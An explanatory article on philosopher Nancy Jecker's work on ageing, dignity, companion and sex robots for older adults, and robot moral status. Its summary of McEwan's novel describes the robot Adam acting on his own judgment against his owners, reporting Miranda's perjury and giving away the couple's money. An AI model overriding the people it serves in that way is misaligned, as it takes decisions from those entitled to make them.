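# Nancy Jecker on robot moral status, care robots and AI existential risk

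## Nancy Jecker's career and the ideas behind the work

Nancy S. Jecker is an American philosopher and bioethicist at the University of Washington School of Medicine in Seattle. Most of her work concerns ageing, justice in health care and what it is to be a person. Since 2020 she has also written about robots and artificial intelligence. She argues that older adults should have access to robots for company and sex, that a robot can have moral standing through its relationships with people, and that talk of AI causing human extinction draws attention away from harms and benefits that are already here.

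Jecker's *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) lists three philosophy degrees: a bachelor's and a master's from Stanford, both in 1982, and a doctorate from the University of Washington in 1986. She joined the university's medical school in 1988 and became a full professor ten years later. The International Association of Bioethics elected her president for 2022–24. According to the University of Washington's page *Nancy S. Jecker, PhD*, she holds visiting professorships at the University of Johannesburg and the Chinese University of Hong Kong and has won three fellowships from the Japanese Society for the Promotion of Science.

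Jecker edited a collection on ageing and ethics in 1991. *Wrong Medicine*, written with Lawrence Schneiderman and first published in 1995, is about medical futility, meaning treatment that can no longer benefit the patient. She returned to ageing in *Ending Midlife Bias* (2020), and in 2025 published *What is a Person?* with the philosopher Caesar Atuire. She has also written a good deal about COVID-19 vaccines.

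### From ageing to robots

Jecker told a business journalist that she first thought about robots while researching a chapter of her book on ageing, about machines that help older people get out of bed, eat, dress and bathe (Culverwell, *No shame here*, 2020). These "carebots" led her to consider companion robots and then sex robots. In the University of Washington's news release *Could robots for sex, friendship improve our aging society?*, she traces her interest to the shrinking supply of workers who can look after dependent older adults.

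In the same release, Jecker recommends Japan as a model because Shinto belief places spirits in inanimate things as well as living ones, which makes a robot companion less strange. She later wrote with Eisuke Nakazawa about Eastern and Western approaches to AI ethics. Atuire and Martin Odei Ajei, both then at the University of Ghana, worked with her on applying African philosophy to robots. In the 2020 papers, Jecker asks what robots can do for people, and from 2021 she also asks what people might owe to robots.

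Her main papers and chapters on robots and AI are:

- **2020:** "Nothing to be Ashamed of", on sex robots for older adults with disabilities; "You've Got a Friend in Me", on companion robots.
- **2021:** "Can We Wrong a Robot?"; "My Friend the Robot"; a reply to critics of the sex robot paper; the chapter "Sociable Robots for Later Life".
- **2022:** "The Moral Standing of Social Robots" and "Two Steps Forward", both with Atuire and Ajei; "Bridging East-West Differences in International Ethics Guidance for AI and Robotics", with Nakazawa.
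- **2024:** "AI and the Falling Sky", on existential risk, with Atuire and three others; two papers on loneliness, one about social robots and one about "digital humans".
- **2025:** "Person, Not Thing", on personhood for social robots.
- **2026:** a paper on chatbots and social robots for mental health, with Nakazawa and two others; "What Might Confucius Say?", on digital copies of people who are newly dead, dying or comatose.

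### Dignity, capabilities and midlife bias

The capability approach began with the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. To judge whether a society treats someone justly, they look at what that person is really able to do and be, instead of counting income or asking how satisfied the person feels. Jecker adapts Nussbaum's list of central capabilities and uses it to spell out what dignity requires. Her version in *Dignity Across the Lifespan* (2023) has ten entries:

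1. having an unfinished life story
2. health
3. bodily integrity, or being able to use one's body for one's own goals
4. senses, imagination and thought
5. feeling and expressing emotions
6. practical reason, or being able to reflect on and choose a plan of life
7. affiliation with other people
8. living in relation to nature and other species
9. play
10. some control over one's immediate surroundings

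The first entry is the least familiar. Nussbaum means a life of normal length, while Jecker, in *Sociable Robots for Later Life* (2021), interprets the capability in terms of a person's life story. A woman of ninety-four has outlived the average, but her story can still be under way, and on Jecker's reading that gives others something to protect.

Jecker derives a rule from the list, the Principle of Dignified Lives. A just society makes reasonable efforts to keep everyone above a threshold of these capabilities, set at the level a person needs to live without humiliation. The rule applies at every moment of life, so a comfortable middle age does not excuse leaving someone unwashed in old age. Jecker pairs it with a Principle of Relational Equality, which requires that people be able to stand before one another as equals. This second principle covers whole lives, so an advantage at one age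 can make up for a disadvantage at another, provided nobody ever drops below the threshold.

What counts as a reasonable effort depends on the society's wealth, the person's stage of life and what that person needs to turn resources into abilities. A blind person may need more or different help than a sighted person to reach the same level. The duty is only to provide opportunity, because Jecker follows Nussbaum in separating a capability from its exercise. Someone who declines a real chance to play or to be intimate has lost nothing that justice guarantees. The robot papers are therefore arguments about access to such opportunities.

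Jecker rejects Kant's view that human dignity rests on rationality, since it would leave out infants and many people with dementia. In *Ending Midlife Bias*, a human being who has even one of the central capabilities, such as showing affection or enjoying the senses, has a dignity that others must respect. *Leading* a dignified life requires all of the capabilities, or a cluster of them, at the threshold level. The requirement for having dignity is very low, but it may still be too high for Jecker's own purposes. Jecker holds that a comatose patient can suffer an indignity, and a whole chapter of the book concerns duties to the dying and the dead. Yet the comatose and the dead can do none of the things on the list, unless having an unfinished story counts as an ability, which is not what the word usually means.

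Midlife bias is Jecker's term for the habit of judging every stage of life by the values of middle age, especially autonomy. Her criticism of it rests on what she calls the life stage relativity of values, the claim that different values should take priority at different ages. Small children depend on others, so care, trust and nurture come first. Autonomy matters most for adults in their prime, who can choose a plan of life and carry it out. Later, as chronic illness and disability become more likely, Jecker emphasizes protecting one's remaining capabilities and self-respect. Dignity is her main example of a value that becomes more important with age. A healthy forty-year-old seldom has cause to think about dignity in washing and dressing, but an eighty-five-year-old who needs help with them every morning may care more about being treated respectfully than about choosing the time. Jecker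 finds a version of midlife bias in robotics, where the literature emphasizes machines that extend autonomy, and she wants them to extend care as well.

The idea grew out of a dispute about rationing health care. In *Justice Between Age Groups* (2013), Jecker criticized the prudential lifespan account, the philosopher Norman Daniels's method for dividing care between young and old. Daniels asks what a prudent person would set aside for each stage of life without knowing their own age. He reasons that this person will protect their interests at every stage, since all of those interests are their own.

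Jecker answers that people can be prejudiced against their own future selves. She cites the psychologists Mahzarin Banaji and Anthony Greenwald, who report that 80% of Americans associate "good" more strongly with "young" than with "old", and that older respondents do so as much as younger ones. A defender of Daniels can reply that this describes actual people, and that a thought experiment can assume planners without prejudice. Jecker's other answer is harder to avoid by changing the assumptions. Anyone able to take part in the exercise must be a competent reasoner, so small children and people with serious cognitive impairment have no voice in it.

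In *Values across Ages*, Gilleard (2021) reviewed the book and found the case strong, but made a related complaint about her own framework, that Jecker characterises later life by its diseases and disabilities and considers few values beyond autonomy and dignity. This seems right as a criticism of a general theory of old age, since many people of seventy-five are busy carrying out plans. It is a weaker objection to the robot papers, whose central cases are people already disabled, isolated or bereaved.

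### Moral status and where it comes from

A society can use a list of human capabilities to work out what it owes its older members, but it can't use that list directly to ask whether anyone owes anything to a machine. Jecker turned to the debate about moral status for that question.

A being has *moral status*, or moral standing, if it counts morally in its own right. Someone who smashes a neighbour's car wrongs the neighbour, not the car, and the dispute is over whether all robots are like the car in this respect. A *moral patient* is a being that can be wronged, even if it is not itself capable of right and wrong. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* gives animals as the standard case, because they can suffer. A *person*, in this debate, is a being of high moral status, often with a right to life. In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022) distinguish "person"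 from "human being", which they use only for living members of the species. In *Two Steps Forward* (2022), a reply to a critic, they insist that their definition of "person" is purely formal, meaning that it leaves open what a being must be like, or do, to qualify.

Most Western moral philosophers fill that gap by looking at the being itself. The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has laid out their reasoning in three steps, which he and the American philosopher David Gunkel restate in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (2025):

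1. Some property is sufficient for moral status.
2. This entity has the property.
3. So this entity has moral status.

For Kantians, the property is reflective rationality, the ability to step back from an inclination and ask whether to act on it. Kant thought animals lacked it but allowed that intelligent extraterrestrials might have it, so a sufficiently reflective robot could qualify too. Utilitarians look instead to the capacity for pleasure and pain; Jeremy Bentham asked whether a being can suffer. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei treat that capacity as enough for *personhood* on the utilitarian view, but this is hasty. Peter Singer, probably the best-known living utilitarian, counts the suffering of every sentient being but reserves the word "person" for beings aware of themselves over time.

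Gunkel and Coeckelbergh object that the second step requires people to know whether a particular AI system feels anything, which they may have no way to establish. Jecker and her Ghanaian co-authors also object on historical grounds, pointing out that tests of intellect and rationality have served to exclude women, non-white people, children and people with cognitive impairments.

The "relational turn" that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel lead reverses the order of explanation. On this account, people meet a stranger, a dog or a machine as something already in a relationship to them, and they have to respond before they know what it is like inside. They "find" the properties that justify the response only afterwards. Gunkel starts from Emmanuel Levinas, the French philosopher for whom ethics begins in the encounter with another, while Coeckelbergh stresses how language and culture shape what people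 see. Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021) add in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* that Gunkel's robots get their moral standing directly from the encounter, whereas Coeckelbergh's get it indirectly, from the value that people place on them.

Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, argues that relationalism is really a property-based view, because how people relate to something depends on what it is like. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never excluded properties and only deny that properties come first. This is a fair answer to Sætra, because a property can help cause a relationship without being what justifies moral concern. It works less well against the philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom they also quote, because an account of how people come to ascribe moral status does not settle whether they ascribe it correctly. Nyholm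 grants that people usually respond first and reason later, but still holds that a being's mental properties bear on which treatment is appropriate.

John Danaher addresses the problem of hidden minds differently. His *ethical behaviourism* grounds moral duties in observable behaviour. If a robot consistently behaves like a being whose moral status people already accept, it has that status too, whatever is going on inside. Because behaviour is still a fact about the robot, his view is closer to the property-based view than it may first appear. For Danaher, a machine that behaved just like a dog would have moral status even if nobody had ever kept it, whereas on a relational view it would not yet have a claim on anyone. The debate continues, and Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, find shortcomings in the property-based, behaviourist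 and relational views after comparing all three.

Jecker takes a relational approach. In *Can we wrong a robot?* (2021), she distinguishes intrinsic properties, human responses and values inherent in relationships, and develops the last. Her view seems to differ from Coeckelbergh's indirect view, since the value would lie in the relationship itself and not merely in a person's attitude to the robot.

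From 2022 she bases her account of relationships largely on *ubuntu*, a sub-Saharan African ethic whose Zulu name is often translated as "humanness". Its best-known maxim, that a person is a person through other persons, means both that nobody becomes a person alone and that people should live together in harmony and mutual care. The philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti holds that a human being attains personhood gradually by growing into a community. Kwame Gyekye ties personhood to good character, so a human being who behaves badly enough can fail to be a person. African philosophers disagree about how much of personhood relationships explain, and *Beyond the Algorithm* treats ubuntu as a family of theories rather than a report of what Africans "really believe". Jecker, Atuire and Ajei use "African" and "Western" for views that are common in a region, though not everyone there holds them and people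 elsewhere may share them.

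## Robots for company, care and sex in later life

Jecker begins the 2021 chapter *Sociable Robots for Later Life* with a woman named Mary, who is eighty-two and lives alone. Two months before applying for a home robot, Mary had a stroke that left her unable to walk, speak coherently or move her right side. A month after the stroke her husband of twenty-three years died suddenly. She now takes Prozac for depression. Jecker offers her three designs:

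- A **carebot** helps with eating, bathing, dressing, moving about and using the toilet.
- A **friendbot** does all this and keeps Mary company. It smiles, sings songs she likes, plays cards with her and invites her outdoors.
- A **sexbot** does everything the friendbot does, and also cuddles, massages and stimulates her, learning her preferences as it goes.

Jecker thinks the sexbot might suit Mary best, because it comes closest to giving her back the life she had. Her husband had dressed and bathed her, taken her for walks and slept with her, and after the stroke he let her know that he still found her desirable. His desire is the hardest thing for a robot to replace, because a robot can stroke Mary's arm but doesn't desire her. If she knows this, its touch may do little for her confidence. It would also be hard to use the sexbot as intended, because it is meant to ask Mary what she likes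 and she can't speak coherently.

Three further cases connect the designs to Jecker's list of central capabilities. Adolfo, a frail man of ninety-four, lives in an Italian village, and his daughter has less time to look after him now that she has taken a job. Li Wei, an eighty-one-year-old widower in Hong Kong, has lost touch with nearly everyone. Antonio is sixty-eight and has plenty of friends, but he wants sex and his disabled wife no longer does.

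| Capability at risk | Carebot (Adolfo) | Friendbot (Li Wei) | Sexbot (Antonio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished life story | yes | yes | yes |
| Health | yes | yes | yes |
| Bodily integrity | yes | – | yes |
| Senses, imagination, thought | – | – | yes |
| Emotions | – | yes | yes |
| Affiliation | – | yes | yes |
| Play | – | yes | – |
| Control over surroundings | yes | – | – |

The entries are based on what each man lacks, so the friendbot's entry for bodily integrity is blank even though the friendbot can do a carebot's work. The disagreement is about affiliation, which Jecker defines as being able to live for and in relation to others. Hardly anyone disputes that a machine could lift Adolfo out of bed safely.

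### The case for companion robots

In *You've got a friend in me* (2020), Jecker proposed robot companions for lonely older people. It was the first year of COVID-19, when half the world's population was under distancing orders and many care homes had shut out even relatives. The argument starts with the health risks of isolation (having little contact with others) and loneliness (feeling the lack of it). A report that year from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had linked both to early death, at rates that rival those for smoking and obesity. In the 2021 chapter, Jecker adds the report's figures for particular illnesses, including a 50% higher rate of dementia and a 32% higher rate of stroke. These figures are associations, and illness also keeps people at home, so they don't show how much dementia a companion would prevent.

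There is also a shortage of people to care for older adults. About 22% of Americans over sixty-five are "elder orphans", who live alone with little or no support, and in Japan the share of older people living alone rose from 7% in 1960 to 33% in 2005. Families have fewer working-age members to help, and more women have paid jobs. Rich countries fill the gap with migrant carers. Employers sometimes cheat these workers of wages or keep them on call around the clock, and the poorer countries they leave become short of carers themselves.

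Jecker then points to robots that already help, such as a robotic dog that reduced loneliness as much as a living one in an experiment in long-term care facilities. She expects a friendbot to do more than a mechanical pet, since it could joke, share memories and persuade Li Wei to go for a walk. Finally, she argues from the principle of dignity that a just society should make reasonable efforts to provide access to a friendbot if one could bring an isolated person up to the threshold for affiliation, emotion and play.

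The 2020 paper answers four objections, about coercive design, the replacement of humans, privacy and counterfeit companionship. The chapter illustrates the objection about coercive design with an imagined case in which Adolfo worries that a manufacturer has built his robot to keep him dependent. Jecker proposes regulating such robots, perhaps as medical equipment.

Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow raised the replacement objection as early as 2006, describing a care home in which robots wash, feed and entertain the residents, who need never talk to a human being except one another and the odd visitor. Jecker replies that ageing societies will not have enough human carers, and that recruiting them from abroad has led to abuse. This is a good reason to want robots *as well as* people, but it does little to prevent the kind of care home the Sparrows describe, because a manager with a tight budget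 can use a robot to cut staff whether or not staff are scarce. Governments could also deal with the abuse of migrant workers by enforcing labour law.

The more philosophical worry is that robots offer only counterfeit companionship. Aristotle held that friends wish each other well and know that they do, and a robot doesn't wish anyone well. Jecker answers that this describes only one kind of friendship, between mature and cognitively intact adults. She places relationships on a continuum of reciprocity. Two such adults are at one end, a parent and toddler are in between, and a carer with an unconscious patient or a person with a robotic pet is at the other end. She says that what matters in all of them is that care is expressed. She answers the complaint that robots don't really care by citing experiments in which people felt cared for by even a simple on-screen character that behaved with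 empathy.

The continuum shows that one-sided relationships can be worth having. But in most of her one-sided examples, the human *gives* care to someone who can't return it. A nurse may find great meaning in looking after an unconscious patient, but nobody would suggest that the patient could relieve the nurse's loneliness. Li Wei needs company, and the examples don't establish that he can get it from something with no inner life.

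A closely related objection is that these robots deceive their users. In *Pride or shame?*, a short piece for a medical ethics blog, Jecker says that a person may enjoy a robot as a robot, without believing anything false about it. She adds that even where some illusion is involved, certain older people may care less about the truth than about having something to look forward to. The first answer seems right for many users, since people often grow fond of objects. The second is harder to reconcile with her criticism of ageism, unless older people decide for themselves how much truth to give up.

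Jecker ultimately thinks it matters little whether friendbots count as real friends, provided the relationship adds value to a person's life and restores capabilities. This is in tension with the capability approach, which doesn't measure justice by how satisfied people feel. Li Wei may feel less lonely with a machine without gaining the ability to live in relation to *others*. At this point in the chapter, Jecker's wording changes, and he is instead described as living in relation to "something outside themselves".

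### Evidence on loneliness

Research on companion robots mostly measures how lonely people feel. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025), in *Wired for companionship*, combined 19 studies of older adults, with a total of 1,083 participants, and found that social robots significantly reduced loneliness. The effect was larger in the studies with control groups, which is encouraging because uncontrolled studies usually overstate a treatment's benefits.

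The studies are small, averaging 57 people, and cover machines as different as robotic cats and voice assistants. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash dropped the checklist's items on blinding when they rated the studies' quality, because participants know whether they have a robot. That is reasonable, but some people may have reported feeling better because they knew the researchers hoped they would. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash also cite a review of earlier reviews that found no significant overall effect on depression, anxiety or quality of life.

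These results support Jecker's premise that robots could form part of a reasonable effort to support capabilities, but only for one outcome. People in institutions benefited more than people living at home, as Mary and Li Wei do. The type of robot made no significant difference, so there is no sign yet that a humanlike companion helps more than a mechanical pet, though no one has tested a machine as capable as the friendbot Jecker imagines. Effects were stronger in Japan and Turkey than in the United States. The Japanese result fits her view of Japan as unusually open to robots, but Shinto can't explain the Turkish one.

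### Sex robots and what society owes

*Nothing to be ashamed of* (2021), which appeared online in November 2020, applies the same reasoning to sex. The legal scholar Alexander Boni-Saenz, one of four commentators whom the *Journal of Medical Ethics* invited to respond, sets out the argument in five parts. In slightly shortened form, Boni-Saenz, in *Are sex robots enough?*, gives them as follows:

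1. Older adults often have disabilities that impair sexual functioning.
2. Sexual functioning is linked to central capabilities: having a life story of one's own, health, bodily integrity, emotion, close affiliation, and choosing a plan of life.
3. Respect for dignity requires society to take reasonable steps to support these capabilities at a minimal threshold.
4. Providing access to sex robots is part of taking reasonable steps.
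5. So society ought to do what it reasonably can to give older adults access to sex robots if a disability impairs their sexual functioning.

Jecker spends much of the paper arguing against the idea that old people don't want sex. According to Medical Xpress (2020), she cites a 2007 American study in which 53% of people aged 65 to 74 were sexually active, as were 26% of those aged 75 to 85. She also complains that doctors rarely raise the subject and that the industry designs its robots for young, able-bodied men. None of the commentators disputes this part.

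The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise, and the conclusion is stronger in some texts than in others. In *Sex robots for older adults with disabilities*, her reply to the commentators, Jecker says that societies "ought to take reasonable steps" to make the robots available. In *Pride or shame?* she says that societies "should consider making reasonable efforts" to support sexual functioning, which in future "might entail" robots. The formal argument in the 2021 chapter concludes only that respecting dignity "may require" reasonable efforts to provide access.

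None of these wordings gives anyone an unconditional right to a robot. The duty applies only if the machines work, their cost is reasonable and the person has no other way to reach the threshold. The chapter's premises also support nothing stronger than "may require", since one premise is only that robots *could* be part of a reasonable effort. To justify "ought", Jecker would have to compare robots with cheaper measures, such as sexual counselling or more privacy in care homes. She also makes a more modest claim, which a manufacturer could act on now without public money, that if sex robots are available to anyone, they should be available to the people who need them most.

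### The commentators and Jecker's answers

The bluntest of the four was Robert Sparrow (2020), who had also described the robot-run care home. In *Sex robot fantasies* he accuses Jecker of exaggerating what the machines will be able to do for the foreseeable future. He also argues that they are toys, and that sex with one is masturbation because only one person is in the room. Jecker's case rests on the opposite view. BioEdge's *Sex robots can offer the intimacy that the elderly disabled crave* quotes her as writing that "people bond to sex robots and feel close to them", which she thinks makes relationships possible as well as pleasure. Because she is writing about future robots, she has a fair answer to the complaint about exaggeration, but not to the objection that only one person is present, unless a future robot would count as a person.

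Tom Sorell, a philosopher at the University of Warwick whose work on robot carers Jecker cites in defence of friendbots, argues that sex robots can't provide affiliation, because affiliation needs two wills and a robot only carries out its owner's script. He writes that a human partner who was always aroused on demand would have handed over their sexual will, and that a robot is permanently in that position. In *Commentary on Jecker*, he accepts that people may use sex robots, which may relieve serious distress, but points out that vibrators do that too. If he is right, sex robots might still support health and bodily integrity, but they would not support affiliation, the capability that was supposed to set them apart from cheaper devices.

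Sorell also objects that young people who want a sex life and have never had one may be worse off than a couple whose good one is fading. Jecker replies that she accepts that people can lose sexual function at any age. The later chapter partly answers him, since nothing in Antonio's story suggests that he is disabled himself. Sorell's other objection is that dignity is the wrong value to invoke, because sex is often good for being animal and spontaneous, whereas dignity has to do with rational equals recognizing one another. Jecker's position is stronger here, because that is roughly the Kantian idea of dignity, which she rejects. Sorell's alternative is also too weak for her purposes. If someone has a harmless way to meet a need, that shows they may use it, but not that society should help them get it.

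Earp and Grunt-Mejer put a dilemma to Jecker in *Robots and sexual ethics*, their editorial on the exchange. Some critics say that sex with a machine that can't consent rehearses rape and so damages the user's character. Jecker responds that the robot is a mere instrument, with no feelings or wishes. That response weakens as the robot comes to feel more like a partner to its user, but a robot that feels more like a toy can do less for affiliation. She might reply that the damage comes from acting out the overriding of someone's will, which a tender encounter with a robot need not involve. Her design suggestions make that reply harder to defend, since in *Pride or shame?* she wants people to perceive the robots as partners and wants the robots to have sensors that let them "feel sensations".

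Earp and Grunt-Mejer also wonder how a robot would help with the bodily changes Jecker describes, such as vaginal dryness or erectile difficulties. Many couples adapt by no longer assuming that sex must mean intercourse, and some enjoy sex more as a result. A campaign for sex robots could imply that old people without youthful stamina have lost something crucial, which would strengthen the ageism Jecker opposes.

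Boni-Saenz is more sympathetic, and has himself proposed legal reforms to make sex easier for older adults with cognitive impairments. He doubts that many people would find a robot adequate for a sexual relationship, though he allows that some who would not have chosen one earlier might accept one in old age. Jecker's best answer to him is in *Pride or shame?*, where she says that for some disabled older people the alternative to a robot is celibacy. Comparing a robot with celibacy helps her case, but her argument then depends on how many older people would prefer a robot to nothing. When they wrote the editorial, Earp and Grunt-Mejer knew of no researchers who had asked them.

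If only consensual sex is ethical, people with dementia who can no longer consent may have to go without it even when they plainly want it. Earp and Grunt-Mejer quote Andria Bianchi, another commentator, who suggests that robots might meet these people's needs whether or not they understand consent. Using a robot would remove the risk of wronging a human partner. But consent also protects the person giving it, and a robot that starts touching someone with dementia could frighten them. Jecker's first answer about deception, that users can enjoy a robot as a robot, is also weakest here, because a user with dementia may not know that it is one. Her 2021 continuum of reciprocity allows for relationships involving people with intellectual impairments, but it concerns the value of those relationships and doesn't explain how to tell what such a user wants.

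### Objectification

Edmund Ugar, a philosopher at the University of Johannesburg, objects to the design of sex robots. *Sex Robots and the Objectification of the Human Body* (Ugar, 2023) draws on sub-Saharan African thought in which the human body is sacred, on one account because human beings carry a vital force from God and on another because they can commune with one another. He argues that building a likeness of a whole human being solely for sexual use treats the body as a thing. He is less troubled by a sex toy shaped like a single organ. He imagines having to explain a sex robot to a twelve-year-old girl who sees that it looks just like her, and who may grow up thinking that people exist for the same purpose.

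Ugar rejects the argument from disability. He thinks sex is morally acceptable only where affection can be mutual. He adds that the robots are too expensive for most disabled people, citing prices from about $3,000 to $10,000, and that they could give satisfaction without looking human. The point about price helps Jecker if anything, since high prices are a common reason for public funding. The point about shape is better, because much of what she wants for Mary, such as soft arms and patient attention, doesn't require a human figure, though she resists making robots cartoonish or obviously fake.

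Ugar predicts that users will come to see other people as objects, but admits he has no evidence for this. He supports the prediction with Kant's claim that someone who masturbates while picturing another person uses that person as a means, but this would condemn most sexual fantasy, with or without a robot. His claim about sacredness doesn't depend on any prediction. It appeals to an idea of dignity that protects what the human form stands for, which conflicts with Jecker's idea of dignity as protecting what the user can do. Ugar doesn't accept every traditional norm. He says African thinkers should revise the view that sex is mainly for procreation, because it excludes people who are not heterosexual.

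### From proposal to safeguards

Jecker's later writing on companionship is more cautious. Lederman and Jecker (2024), in *Social Robots to Fend Off Loneliness?*, take seriously many people's unease about using robots to meet basic emotional needs. They describe one kind of loneliness as the experience of lacking *human* relations that provide certain social goods. A robot may distract someone from that kind of loneliness but can't end it. Jecker did not draw this distinction as sharply in the 2020 friendbot argument. Lederman and Jecker also call for scrutiny of the aims of the companies that sell the robots.

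In the same year Jecker wrote a paper with Sparrow, her harshest critic. In *Digital Humans to Combat Loneliness and Social Isolation*, Jecker, Sparrow and colleagues (2024) consider lifelike AI characters as companions and defend public health policies to address the replacement of humans, inferior relationships, biased algorithms, unequal access and data privacy. Jecker had set out to answer three of these objections in 2020, but here she and her colleagues treat them as reasons for policy. Her co-authors may explain some of the change, which is more a shift of emphasis than a retraction. Her 2026 paper with Nakazawa and two others, on culturally competent chatbots and social robots for mental health, is still about how to use such machines well.

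Sparrow has moved further in the opposite direction. In February 2026, Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection* announced research he led, which calls digital companions for the lonely profoundly unethical. He argues that companies market them as caring when they can't feel anything, and design them to keep people engaged, as social media firms do. He says each conversation with a robot is "one less opportunity" to talk to a human being, and that governments get an excuse not to fix elder care. He also thinks it is disrespectful to offer older people something nobody would consider desirable for the young.

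That last charge reverses Jecker's complaint about ageism, since she finds it ageist to design robots for the young and ignore the old. Both can be right, depending on whether older people choose the robots or are given them in place of staff. Similarly, the claim about lost opportunities applies to a care home that replaces a carer with a machine, but not to an evening when nobody was going to visit Li Wei anyway. Monash University also reports the worry that digital companions will leave people with less physical touch, though a robot with soft arms has an advantage there over a face on a screen.

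## Whether a robot can be wronged or be a person

In *Can we wrong a robot?*, Jecker argues that a person can wrong a machine. Her test case is Samantha, a sex robot shown at an Austrian electronics festival in 2017. According to Burnaby Now's *Do sex dolls deserve respect?*, people there reportedly molested the robot and left it heavily soiled, with damaged breasts and two broken fingers.

Jecker distinguishes three grounds for moral standing. One of them, intrinsic properties, seems unlikely to give Samantha standing, because it can't suffer and has no preferences of its own. Jecker repeats her objection that a test of rationality excludes many human beings, and adds that it excludes most animals. This is a good objection to Kant, but it doesn't work against a test based on the capacity to suffer, since nearly all of those humans and animals can suffer and Samantha can't.

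The robot ethicist Kate Darling appeals to how people respond to robots. She worries that people who tolerate violence against sex robots may come to tolerate violence against women. Jecker answers that such responses depend on design, since a manufacturer can make people fond of a robot by giving it a name, a backstory and soft skin, or prevent this by making it look like equipment. But relationships also depend on design, because a manufacturer who can make people fond of a robot can also make them bond with it.

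Jecker therefore argues that a relationship with a robot may be highly valuable, and that this may itself justify treating the robot with respect. She again appeals to Shinto and its spirits, or *kami*, and says in the University of Washington's *Social robots deserve our appreciation, bioethicist says* that people in Japan value robots "for their own sake". She also draws on deep ecology, the environmental philosophy of the Norwegian Arne Næss, and on the reverence of Nepal's Sherpa people for the Himalayas. She suggests that people would treat robots better if they thought about them a little as they think about a majestic mountain.

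Neither tradition quite supports a relational view. If *kami* inhabit everything, they also inhabit robotic vacuum cleaners, which Jecker regards as simple instruments. Sætra explains in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* that, in deep ecology, a thing has value because of what it is, whatever people think of it. A mountain that nobody has ever seen would have this value, but on Jecker's account a robot still in its box would not. Still, the traditions show that treating unfeeling things as more than tools is neither rare nor confused.

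### Who is wronged?

According to the University of Washington, Jecker holds that robots deserve respect as contributors to valued relationships. That description also fits a wedding ring that a widow treasures for its own sake. A thief who melts the ring down wrongs the widow, but nobody thinks he wrongs the ring. So a thing can be valuable beyond its usefulness without being something that anyone can wrong.

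The difference matters most when the only person who values a robot is the one who damages it. Suppose a man who lives alone has grown fond of his robotic dog, then kicks it down the stairs. He has wronged no other owner or friend, so if he has wronged anyone, it must be the dog. But the kick may also mean that he has stopped valuing the relationship, in which case the dog loses its claim to respect at the moment he kicks it. Samantha is an even harder case, because visitors to a festival had no close relationship with the robot.

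Jecker could reply that a robot takes part in a relationship in a way a ring can't, because it responds to people. That reply would make the robot's own conduct important, as it is in the paper she wrote the next year with Atuire and Ajei.

### Klara and Adam

Jecker, Atuire and Ajei go beyond moral standing to personhood. Their main example is Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* and an "artificial friend" to Josie, a seriously ill girl. Josie's mother, who has already lost one child, plans for Klara to "continue" Josie if she dies. Klara eventually decides that the plan would have failed, because what was special about Josie "was inside those who loved her".

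The three philosophers argue that Klara could never be the same individual as Josie but could still be a person, as Josie is. By the standards of ubuntu, they argue, she is one, because she has lived among people since her days in the shop, becomes part of Josie's family, and is a loyal friend whom others love. Later models, the B3s, are technically superior, but customers never take to them. Menkiti thinks human beings grow into personhood by joining a community. On the three philosophers' view, a robot could do the same, and people would acquire duties to it along the way.

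At the end of the novel, Klara is in a junkyard, where the manager of her old shop tells her she was one of the finest. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei cite this as evidence of her excellence. But they don't pursue another question the scene raises, which is what Josie's family owed Klara if she is a person.

Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is the opposite case. He belongs to Charlie, who chose Adam's settings with his girlfriend, Miranda. Years earlier, Miranda's closest friend was raped and later killed herself, and Miranda lied in court to convict the rapist. Adam reports the lie and Miranda goes to prison. He also gives away the money he has earned for the couple, which wrecks their plans to buy a home and delays their adoption of a small boy. Charlie smashes Adam's head with a hammer, and only later hears from Alan Turing, still alive in the novel, that Adam was sentient.

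Adam can feel and reason, so the authors think he would be a person for Kantians and utilitarians. They argue that he is not a person under ubuntu because he lacks loyalty and mercy and can't become part of a human community. The story supports this less clearly than they suggest. In McEwan's novel, Adam falls in love with Miranda and writes poems to her, and the couple later agree that he cared for them in his own way.

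The paper summarizes the three theories in a table:

| Condition for personhood | Ubuntu | Kantian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Necessary:* communing with others | yes | no | no |
| *Necessary:* pro-social virtues | yes | no | no |
| *Necessary:* sentience | no | yes | yes |
| *Necessary:* rationality | yes | yes | no |
| *Necessary:* deductive moral reasoning | no | yes | no |
| *Sufficient:* communing and pro-social virtues | yes | no | no |
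| *Sufficient:* sentience alone | no | no | yes |
| *Sufficient:* sentience, rationality and deductive moral reasoning | no | yes | yes |

The ubuntu column looks inconsistent because it lists rationality as necessary but communing and pro-social virtues as together sufficient. Both can be true only if anything that communes and has those virtues must also be rational. The paper makes only the weaker claim that thinking may turn out to be integral to virtues such as kindness. It adds that Klara could arguably have been a person with far less intelligence, so the rationality required must be modest. Even a modest requirement could exclude some of the people with cognitive impairments whose exclusion the paper criticizes.

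### Saving a human or a robot

If only one of the robot Klara and the human Josie can be saved, Jecker, Atuire and Ajei hold that any rescuer, human or robot, should save Josie, other things being equal. They base this on the view that moral status reflects how well a being relates to *humans*, not on loyalty to one's own kind, which would let robots put other robots first. They see the same priority in the Iraq war, where soldiers gave medals and funerals to bomb-disposal robots called PackBots but still sent them to the bombs in place of people.

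This is enough to rank today's robots below humans, because none of them is like Klara. The authors then imagine Klara-Q+, who can relate to Josie better than any human could. She might rank below humans, level with them (in which case the rescuer might toss a coin) or above them. The authors place her below humans. They explain that people, because their standpoint is human, measure personhood by the capacity to relate to humans and also set its boundaries in human terms.

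That doesn't follow. A human standpoint explains why the capacity to relate to people is the measure of moral status, but Klara-Q+ scores highest on that measure and so should have more moral status than Josie, not less.

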